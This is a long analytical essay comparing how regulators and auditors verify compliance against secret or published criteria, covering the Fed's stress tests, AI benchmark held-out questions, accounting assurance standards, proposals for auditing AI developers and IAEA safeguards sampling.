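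This theory has only one bank and two assets, so it can't establish how much a real agency should publish. In it, the regulator hides the output of its model, but the bank always knows the threshold and also knows how reliable that output tends to be. An agency that hides both the measurement and the threshold can't cite the theorem to justify doing so, because the firms it regulates have little basis for estimating $p$.

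### The Fed's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run secret tests on large banks since the financial crisis of 2007–09. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how they work. Each year the Fed invents a severe recession and uses 21 models to project each bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters. Since 2020 the result has determined part of the bank's capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. This buffer is the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio, from its starting level to its lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends. If a bank's capital is projected to fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9%, and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%.

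The Federal Reserve published the recession scenario for its bank stress test before the test. From 2019 it also described the structure of its models and their most important variables, but it did not publish the full equations. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had said in 2016 that full disclosure would let firms "game the system" by taking risks that the test captured badly.

On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and four other business groups sued the Fed over its undisclosed stress-test models. They accepted stress tests and capital buffers but objected to "secret law". They argued that because the models determine how much capital a bank must hold, the Fed had to publish them and invite comments, as US agencies must do with other binding rules. They also complained that buffers could change by billions of dollars from one year to the next for no evident reason.

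The banks replied that supervisors could deal with any bank that tried to game the model. They added that if a bank could improve its result without reducing its risk, this would reveal a weakness in the model that outside experts could help repair. That is a fair answer about any particular weakness, but every model contains simplifications, and a bank that finds one it can profit from has good reason not to mention it in a public comment.

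The Fed had announced the day before the lawsuit that it would propose changes. In October 2025 it published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to publish this documentation every year and invite comments on the scenarios and any material change to the models. The Fed expected these changes to improve the models and help banks plan. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, also expected more market discipline and fairness, according to Hintze (2026).

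Governor Michael Barr opposed the proposal in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and would arrange temporary hedges that improve their test results but would be unrealistic to maintain in a real crisis. Banks might also neglect their own risk models in favour of the Fed's, so the whole system would miss the same risks. He expected comments to push requirements down, because banks would object where a model was too harsh but not where it was too lenient. He also warned that the Fed could not undo the disclosure if it turned out to be a mistake.

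Barr also said that new versions of three groups of models, proposed at the same time, would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. But that estimate is for changing the models, not publishing them, and the Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset much of the increase. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the gaming itself. Barr complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase without trying to quantify the effect on capital.

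In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had warned of, because banks would be holding capital based on an outdated picture of their risks. He had a point, but a delay in the first year doesn't show that delays will happen every year.

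The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to 鲍's article for a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Barr cast the dissenting vote, and from 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements.

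Averaging alone might make banks' results much less volatile. Suppose a bank's results vary independently from year to year, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The change between two consecutive results then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The change between two consecutive two-year averages is $(x_{t+1} - x_{t-1})/2$, which has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, half as much. Real results are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the Fed could have dealt with much of the banks' complaint about volatility without publishing any coefficients.

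The court paused the lawsuit in May 2025 while the Fed rewrote its rules, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* lists it as pending. So the banks have won most of what they wanted without a ruling on whether the secret models were legal. It is too early to know whether Barr was right about gaming. If he was, banks' holdings should shift towards assets that the published models treat leniently. Outside economists can now check for this because they have the equations.

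### Held-out questions in AI benchmarks

Researchers who test AI models have the same problem in a simpler form. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. If the questions are on the internet, they can end up in the text used to train a model, and the model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. Benchmark authors therefore often keep some questions private.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote about a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular public benchmark, and kept them private. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, while many of the leading models of the time did about as well as before. Gaming was therefore real but far from universal, and the public scores alone could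 not have revealed which models it had helped. (It may not have been deliberate either, since a developer can collect test questions by accident.)

Held-out questions protect a test only if the company being tested hasn't seen them. The research group Epoch AI did not publish most of the questions in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. In January 2025, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to a large share of the questions and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them and had not seen a further set. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but for the shared questions outsiders had to rely on its promise, and it had the most to gain from breaking that promise.

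Test questions are probably the easiest thing for a tester to justify keeping secret, because everyone still knows the benchmark's subject and how it is scored. The tester can publish retired questions, and a sceptic can write new ones, as Zhang and colleagues did. However, held-out questions become less useful as they are used. Testing a model means showing it the questions, and if it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record them.

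### The costs

The most immediate drawback of hiding criteria is unpredictability. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks and has an interest in the claim, says that banks hold extra capital in case the Fed's hidden criteria change, and so lend less. Leitner and Williams cite independent evidence that points the same way, a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to reduce mortgage lending. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that an AI developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether officials will want to review it.

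Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that outsiders can't verify the accuracy of a confidential stress-test model, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how an inaccurate one could misdirect banks' resources. The Fed's own staff validate its models and may catch errors, but they work for the institution that built the models. The banks' complaint contrasts the secret models with capital rules that regulators proposed for public comment in 2023. Small businesses, civil-rights advocates and academics criticised the proposal heavily, and senior Fed officials promised to change it substantially. This is evidence that publication attracts objections and that regulators respond to them, but not that the original numbers were wrong. Barr would say that objections like these weaken good rules.

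Hiding the criteria also invites suspicion of favouritism. Londoño writes that people may attribute a favourable government review to cronyism or political standing, and that an unfavourable one raises the same questions. A secret rule doesn't show that officials played favourites, but it prevents honest officials from defending themselves by pointing to the rule and showing that they followed it. A company that passed on its merits can't point to the rule either.

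Finally, secrecy gives an advantage to any firms that have seen the rules. The Fed withheld its equations from all the banks, so none gained an advantage over the others, but the White House briefed only some AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them for review, and that some people feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Partial secrecy is also a poor way to prevent gaming, because the firms that have seen the rules can still game them, while the rest can't plan for them.

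### Secret law

Hiding a criterion can be unlawful. In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. He boarded with them anyway, and staff made him leave the aircraft. The list of articles that passengers could not carry was in the annex to a European regulation, and the European Commission had not published the annex. In *Heinrich* (case C-345/06), the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex had no binding force in so far as it was meant to impose obligations on individuals, who had no opportunity to read it.

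The judgment required that passengers be able to find out what they could pack. But the EU's main regulation on aviation security still kept several matters confidential, including the performance criteria and acceptance tests for security equipment such as scanners.

Lon Fuller gave the classic argument for publication in *The Morality of Law* (1964), in which a king called Rex fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is keeping his legal code secret. Fuller knew that few people read statutes, but thought publication worthwhile because others copy the few who do, and because the public can criticise a bad law only if it knows what the law is. Publication also lets people check whether officials follow the law themselves, just as outsiders want to check whether reviewers applied a standard as written.

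Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) offers a way to decide what has to be public. It distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to respond. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, each hearing only the rules meant for them. The public would hear that robbery is a crime. Judges would also hear that they should excuse someone who robbed under a serious threat. Because the public wouldn't know of this excuse, nobody would give in to threats too easily. Real societies can't separate the two audiences so completely, but the distinction helps explain the airport case, where the list of banned articles is a conduct rule and the scanner's settings are a decision rule.

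The Fed's models are harder to classify. They look like decision rules because staff use them to calculate losses, but banks also choose their loans with the models in mind, and a bank that falls below its capital buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. If a firm has to change its behaviour to avoid a penalty, the rule governs conduct whatever the agency calls it, and the firm should be able to find out what the rule requires, though not necessarily see every calculation. The principle in *Heinrich* would not clearly apply to a voluntary scheme such as the US review of AI models, at least while companies really can refuse.

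### A public trigger and a secret test

A regulator can publish the trigger, the threshold that decides who must come in for review, and hide the tests it then applies. De Mooy notes that American export controls have worked this way for decades. The rules published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, so that companies could work out their obligations, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public measure of computing power or capability as the trigger and classified benchmarks as the tests.

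Lawmakers have already set regulatory thresholds based on computing power. De Mooy cites an earlier federal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in training and a European one of $10^{25}$. A developer can estimate how many operations a model will need before training starts, and publishing the threshold reveals nothing about how to carry out an attack.

A public threshold is easy to stay under. De Mooy warns that a developer can arrange its training to fall just below it. Better algorithms can also produce the same capability with less computing, and additional training that takes little computing can make a finished model more capable without taking it over the threshold. Public limits on chip exports had a similar problem. In October 2022 the United States restricted the export to China of advanced chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections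 to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to fall outside the rule. This was legal, and publishing the limits arguably encouraged it.

De Mooy proposes treating the trigger as a screen rather than a definition of danger. Officials would combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for later changes to a model, and would have the authority to update the criteria. They could also set the trigger well below the level that worries them, so that a developer would have to give up a lot of capability to avoid review. These measures would not prevent all evasion. A lower trigger would also require officials to review more harmless models, and each extra power to review models below the trigger would make the scheme less predictable.

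But publishing a limit also lets outsiders see when a company evades it. Anyone could compare the A800's specifications with the rule and see what Nvidia had done, and in October 2023 officials dropped the test of connection speed and tightened the controls. If they had told only Nvidia the limit, it could have designed the same chip, and outsiders would have had no way of knowing why the chip's connections were slow.

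## Can a financial-style audit vouch for criteria the reader cannot see?

Accountants' own rules largely forbid an auditor from checking a product against a secret standard and telling the public whether it passed, because readers of the auditor's opinion must have the criteria. The rules do let the auditor withhold the evidence. Shareholders, for example, accept an auditor's opinion on records they never see.

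### How an opinion stands in for evidence

Suppose a published rule requires padlock makers to test one lock from every batch. The maker of the Model 7 says it did so throughout last year and hires an accounting firm to confirm this. Under ISAE 3000, this is an assurance engagement. It requires a claimant, a practitioner, intended users, a subject that people can measure consistently, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Here the subject is the factory's testing, the criterion is the published rule, and most of the evidence is in the factory's records.

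Readers never see those records, so they rely on how well the practitioner gathers and weighs them. Under ISAE 3000, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, and when the practitioner watches something happen rather than asking about it. The practitioner might therefore watch some tests and compare the factory's log with a supplier's invoices for drill bits. The practitioner also asks the maker to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant, and treats a refusal as evidence. Telling the maker exactly what will be checked is unwise because it makes the checks too predictable.

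An engagement gives one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and states positively that the maker complied with the rule in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, perhaps mostly asking questions and looking for odd patterns in the figures, and reports only having found nothing to suggest that the maker had not complied.

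A little arithmetic shows how much the amount of work matters. Suppose the factory skipped the test for a fraction $p$ of its batches. If the practitioner checks $n$ batches at random out of a very large number, the probability of finding no skipped test is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the factory skipped 5% of its tests, a practitioner who checks 20 batches has a 36% chance of missing the problem, while one who checks 59 has a chance of just under 5%. Real engagements also involve a lot of judgement, and practitioners can't ordinarily put a number on the assurance they give. But a reader who has never seen a batch record can learn something definite from the opinion.

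The words "in all material respects" allow for small errors. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the intended users' decisions. ISAE 3000 gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke a tenth, where the practitioner has to judge whether it complied with the law as a whole. Missing a threshold is one relevant factor, so if a lock has to last five minutes and lasts four minutes fifty seconds, the missing ten seconds may well be material. A practitioner who finds a material but limited problem gives a qualified opinion, which approves everything "except for" that problem. A pervasive problem calls for an adverse opinion, and a practitioner who could not get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

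The value of such an audit depends on the practitioner's independence. The accountants' ethics code lists five threats to independence: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, acting as the client's advocate, familiarity and intimidation. A practitioner who finds a threat has to remove its cause, reduce the threat to an acceptable level or withdraw. The client usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a self-interest threat in almost every engagement. The profession has accepted this threat rather than removed it.

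### Readers must have the criteria

Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner has to establish that the criteria are suitable and will "be available to the intended users". Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results from applying them, so vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. The claimant can make criteria available by publishing them or including them in its statement, and the practitioner can include them in the report. Some criteria, such as measuring time in hours and minutes, need no explanation.

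The American rules are much the same. *AT Section 101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, lets a practitioner accept an engagement only if there are "criteria that are suitable and available to users". Practitioners typically use the PCAOB's version only when a regulator or similar body requires it, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2022), an industry group. Most other work follows newer standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which are based on ISAE 3000 (Journal of Accountancy, *Clarified attestation standards issued*). One of these, AT-C 105, covers all attestation engagements and requires the practitioner to determine that the criteria "are suitable and will be available to the intended users" (AICPA, *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review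 Engagements*). In February 2026 the AICPA's standards board proposed revising these standards (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*), but the changes would not take effect until June 2029 (Accounting Today, *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*).

An exception applies to criteria that only certain people have, such as the terms of a private contract. The practitioner can then write a restricted-use report. Under the PCAOB's text, the report's last paragraph must name the permitted readers, state that the report is "intended solely for the information and use of" them, and warn everyone else not to use it. AT-C 205, the AICPA's standard for examinations that give reasonable assurance, also calls for an alert when only specified parties have the criteria, according to CPA Academy, a training provider. ISAE 3000 requires a warning that the criteria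 serve a special purpose, but lets the practitioner decide whether to also restrict the report to named readers.

An agency and the maker of the Model 7 could therefore share a secret lock standard and commission an audit against it, and the opinion might be excellent evidence for both of them. The maker may also show the report to the warehouse owner, since the practitioner isn't responsible for controlling where a client sends it, but it will contain a notice that he should not rely on it. Publishing the report doesn't remove that notice. PCAOB's *AS 3305*, which covers accounts that a company has prepared under a regulator's own rules, restricts use of the auditor's report to the company and the regulator even when the law makes the report a public record.

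Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must refuse an assurance engagement if the criteria won't be available to the intended users, unless the law requires the work. If it does, the report must not claim to follow the standard. Outsiders therefore have good reason to distrust a report on secret criteria that is addressed to the general public and cites ISAE 3000.

The US government has made a similar exception for itself. In 2018 the board that sets accounting rules for federal agencies adopted Statement 56, which lets agencies alter their published financial statements to protect classified information. The standard also allows the board to issue classified interpretations. A reader of an agency's accounts may therefore be unable to learn every rule behind the figures, even if an auditor with clearance has read those rules and given a clean opinion.

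ISAE 3000 also requires a practitioner who uses a symbol, such as a seal, to express a conclusion to provide a written report with it. Under the standard, "substantial compliance" is not an adequate description because it may mislead readers. The stamp on the Model 7's box would fail the report requirement because buyers have no report to read. But these rules bind accountants, and neither a padlock maker nor the White House has to follow them. When Anthropic wrote that government researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", nobody had performed an assurance engagement.

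An auditor's word that the criteria are suitable may not be enough for readers who cannot see them, because suitability depends on what the reader wants to decide. ISAE 3000 warns that criteria meant for a regulator may not suit a broader group of users. An auditor might correctly judge that a lock standard suits government offices, without knowing that the warehouse owner's guard comes round only every twenty minutes. The rule that readers must be able to see the criteria therefore matters, even though shareholders already trust the auditor about invoices and few of them have read the accounting standards.

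Lon Fuller's case for publishing statutes also applies to accounting rules, because analysts, journalists and rivals who know the rules can object to them on everyone else's behalf. When the criteria are undisclosed, an auditor could partly allow for differences among readers by consulting a wide range of them beforehand, but it is harder to see what could replace the critics.

### SOC 2 and SOC 3

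Cloud companies have a problem that looks similar. A hospital wants to know that a cloud company keeps its records safe, but the company doesn't want to publish the details of its defences. The usual answer is a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, for which an accounting firm examines the company's controls, the procedures and technical measures meant to keep the data safe.

The criteria used in SOC 2 and SOC 3 audits are public. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) prints them in full, after a public consultation, and notes that publication makes them available to the reports' readers. A type 1 SOC 2 report covers whether the company has designed suitable controls. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. A SOC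 3 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed tests. Companies generally show SOC 2 reports only to customers and others who know enough to use them, often under a confidentiality agreement, but may post SOC 3 reports on their websites.

A SOC 3 report thus gives the public a verdict based on private evidence and public criteria. This works, but the criteria are less definite than they look. Criterion CC6.4 requires a company to limit physical access to places such as data centres "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 engagement, those objectives are mainly the company's commitments to its own customers. The availability criteria set no minimum level of performance. A company that promises 99% uptime can be down for more than three and a half days a year, and one that promises 99.99% for about 53 minutes, yet both could earn a clean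 report.

A hospital can look up the company's availability promise in its contract. If it couldn't, the threshold would in effect be secret, and a clean SOC 3 report on availability would show only that the company had controls suited to keeping some unspecified promise. Similarly, if a government published general criteria for AI models but put the required levels in a classified annex, outsiders would not know what a pass meant.

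### Who checks the auditors

Readers of an audit opinion can't see the auditor's files either. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to examine those files on readers' behalf. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year and other firms at least once every three years. The listed companies, not the audit firms, pay most of its budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members.

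Each inspection report has a public part, which describes defects in particular audits without naming the clients. In the worst defects, the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. In 2023 inspectors found at least one such defect in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick riskier audits, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for all audits, but it is a reason not to treat an opinion as proof even when the criteria are public.

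The report's other part, on weaknesses in the firm's quality controls, starts out private and by law stays so if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. Otherwise the board can publish it. This gives firms a reason to improve. It also means that once the year and any further proceedings are over, continued secrecy suggests that the firm satisfied the board. Publication can take years. The board criticised Deloitte's quality controls in a report of May 2008, and the public couldn't read that part until October 2011. Outsiders can infer much less from silence about an American AI model, because no public rule requires officials to say anything if a developer fails to fix a problem.

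The PCAOB publishes its auditing standards but keeps secret which audits it is about to inspect, so that firms can't tidy up only those files. In 2015, after doing badly in inspections, KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired an official from the board's inspection staff, who brought confidential information with him. Over the next two years, contacts still at the board passed on lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the papers for some of those audits after the firm had already signed its opinions. The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported it. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for the scheme and for cheating by its auditors on training exams.

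The leak invalidated the sampling, because the expression $(1-p)^n$ assumes that the firm doesn't know which $n$ files the inspector will open. If it does know, it can repair those files and leave the rest, and the inspector may find nothing wrong however large $p$ is. An outsider reading KPMG's improved results could not have told whether the firm had repaired the selected files or improved its auditing. The public standards didn't prevent this, and it took an honest insider to stop it. A regulator that relies on secret test questions for AI models is vulnerable to the same kind of leak, particularly if its staff can leave to work for the developers they have been testing.

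### A rating that a bank may not reveal

American bank supervisors publish their criteria but keep the results confidential, roughly the reverse of what the White House has done with AI models. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating on the same scale. The bank's directors learn the ratings, but the bank generally may not disclose them to anyone else. In 2005 the supervisors reminded banks of this because some insurers were asking for the ratings before selling cover to directors.

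The main argument for keeping bank ratings secret is that publishing a bad one could start a run on a bank that might otherwise recover. Secrecy may also make bankers franker with examiners. But a ban on disclosing only bad ratings wouldn't work, because depositors would assume that any bank that kept quiet had a bad rating. So the ban covers good ratings too, and a bank can't advertise one.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 shows what outsiders miss when supervisors' conclusions are confidential. Supervisors had lowered the bank's management rating to "fair" in the summer of 2022, and when it failed it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this only when the Federal Reserve published a review after the failure. By contrast, the bank's accounts and the accounting rules were public. KPMG had given the accounts a clean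 opinion two weeks before the failure. The accounts valued many of the bank's bonds at cost, as the rules permitted, but a note disclosed that those bonds had lost some $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity. Some investors had read the note and raised the alarm.

The clean opinion thus did not guarantee safety, but people who knew the criteria could see what it left out, which no outsider could do with the rating. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does report every quarter how many banks have an overall rating of 4 or 5, without naming them. Officials could publish similar counts for AI models, such as how many they had reviewed and how many had led them to ask for changes, although there are so few developers that readers might guess the names.

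The ban on advertising a rating might also be worth copying. Under the American AI review, the government publishes no report, but companies can describe its reaction to their models however they like. Requiring developers to either publish the review or not mention it would at least stop them from quoting only the praise.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues want to bring this kind of assurance to AI. Their auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would look at the whole company, including the systems it uses only internally, and compare what they found with its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get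 the full one.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines its risks more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

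Accountants' limited and reasonable assurance differ mainly in how much work the practitioner does, while the AALs also differ in how far the auditor assumes that the company is honest. That seems right for AI, because a developer may understand its system far better than any auditor. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Given the KPMG case, such a body would need rules on where its inspectors can work after they leave.

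An auditor's conclusions also depend on how well it can examine the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate this into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels:

| Access level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send requests and read the outputs | Minimal |
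| AL2 | Grey-box: limited access to internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive |

The main reason to want more access is to avoid false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability that evaluators fail to find. An evaluator who can test only the finished product, with its safeguards in place, may well miss such an ability. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments in their classification exceed 20 working days. The 30 days allowed by Executive Order 14409 contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the US government can have about as much time as any evaluator.

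Evaluators with more access could leak a company's secrets or, in extreme cases, misuse a model that has no safeguards. Those who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. That is plausible for documents, but it is harder to be confident about know-how, because evaluators remember what they learned after their access ends.

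Better access makes a model's score more accurate, and a higher AAL makes the score harder for the company to fake, but outsiders still can't judge what the result means without knowing the threshold. An audit at AAL-4 could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model had met a worthless standard. Of the three kinds of criteria in the proposal, the company's own policies best suit a published audit opinion, because leading developers already publish them. An auditor could check OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol falls below the "Cyber Critical" threshold, and readers could look up what that threshold is.

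Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria against gaming, which might seem to require some secrecy. The PCAOB's practice suggests that an auditor of AI companies could limit that secrecy by publishing the requirements and withholding the choice of tests, files and dates.

### Auditing the procedure instead

An auditor could do more for outsiders by auditing how an agency applies its secret standard. ISAE 3000 allows an engagement on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist for that aspect but not for the whole. The agency could keep the standard secret and publish a procedure for applying it, which would give the auditor criteria that outsiders can read. The procedure might require officials to record a dated copy of the standard before each test, run every test in it and log any exceptions, exclude reviewers who had recently worked for the developer, and confirm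 that the model on sale is the one they tested.

An auditor with clearance could then report publicly on whether the agency had followed its procedure. The secret standard would become part of the evidence, which is allowed to be private, instead of the criterion for the auditor's opinion. Readers would have every criterion they needed to understand the report. This would cover the first four of the five checks reasonably well, including whether reviewers applied the standard as written, because the auditor could compare the secret text with the test records.

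A financial-style audit would not tell readers whether the standard was any good. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner is expected to consider whether a report on part of a subject meets the readers' needs, and whether more important parts are going unreported. Many readers of a report on an AI review would care most about whether the model was dangerous. The report would have to make clear that it didn't answer that question, and a developer might still imply in a press release that it did. The choice of auditor also matters, because an agency that hires its own has the same influence over it as any other client.

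This kind of audit would fail if the hidden standard were too vague. Under the PCAOB's text, practitioners shouldn't accept work when the criteria are so subjective that competent people couldn't ordinarily reach similar results. The White House framework could have this problem if officials decide case by case instead of applying the classified threshold. An honest auditor would then have to leave that part out of the opinion or turn down the job, and outsiders would learn a good deal from either.

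## How do nuclear inspectors verify without full disclosure?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check civilian nuclear plants against public criteria and keep most of the evidence confidential, much as a financial auditor does. Nuclear warheads are harder to verify because their designs are secret even from inspectors. Physicists have devised equipment for this that compares one object with another and shows only whether they match. No treaty has used it yet, but it comes close to testing a product against a standard that the tester can't read.

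### Counting the material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their civilian nuclear material. Their agreements follow a public model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The state is the claimant, the IAEA is the reviewer, and other governments and the public are the outsiders.

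The state first declares all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. Each plant consists of one or more accounting areas, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves them. From time to time the operator takes stock and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{closing stock}$$

Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements. In a store of fuel rods, which inspectors can count, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. MUF is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the pipes.

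Suppose a plant handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the error in its balance has a standard deviation of 10 kg, or 0.5%. If inspectors investigate only when the material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds two standard deviations, or 20 kg, a thief who takes 8 kg has about an 88% chance of going undetected by this test.

A theft of 8 kg matters because that is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also publishes estimates of how long it would take to turn different materials into bomb components, which help it decide how often to inspect. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched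 uranium.

The IAEA still uses a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium, although the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less and that the agency should lower its threshold to about 1 kg. They could make this case because the figure was public, whereas nobody outside government can do the same for the classified threshold in the American review of AI models.

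Because accounting can miss a theft, the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. After inspectors measure the contents of a store, they can seal the door, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they don't have to measure everything again. The agency's totals for 2025 included nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals, according to an agency video reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency's task is to establish that the material is still there. Each country's own security rules, which are partly secret, govern how it is guarded.

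### How many cans to open

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose a store has 100 cans, each supposed to hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. To steal 8 kg, a thief has to empty at least ten of them. If $N$ is the number of cans, $d$ the number the thief has to falsify and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing them all, the IAEA's formula for the sample size is

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right).$$

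With $\beta$ at 10%, this gives $100 \times (1 - 0.1^{1/10})$, or 20.6, which inspectors round up to 21.

The formula is an approximation. The exact chance that 20 cans drawn at random include none of the ten empty ones is

$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{79}{99} \times \cdots \times \frac{71}{91} \approx 0.095,$$

which is already below 10%. With 19 cans it is about 10.9%, so the smallest sufficient sample is 20.

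If each can holds more plutonium, the thief needs fewer of them and the inspectors have to open more:

| Plutonium in each can | Cans falsified | Sample by the formula | Exact sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 21 | 20 |
| 1.6 kg | 5 | 37 | 37 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 69 | 69 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 90 | 90 |

A thief might instead take 80 g from every can. Every can sampled would then be falsified, but the inspectors' instrument would have to be precise enough to detect a 10% shortfall. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between quick checks, which find empty cans, and slower, more precise measurements, which find small shortfalls. The formula gives only the chance of picking a falsified can, so the chance of detection is lower if the instrument can miss the shortfall.

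The formula is public, but the value of $\beta$ for a particular plant generally isn't. The glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities, for which inspectors would need to open 3, 7 or 21 of the 0.8 kg cans, respectively. The level of checking belongs in an internal IAEA document, so an outsider who hears that inspectors verified the store doesn't know which level they used.

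### Working around a secret

Outsiders can read safeguards agreements such as Iran's, which is in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). They normally can't read the Subsidiary Arrangements, in which the state and the agency settle how the agreement will work in practice. The attachments for individual plants specify the "strategic points" that inspectors may visit on routine inspections, when they otherwise have access only to the records. Without seeing these attachments, outsiders can't tell which parts of a plant a routine inspection left out.

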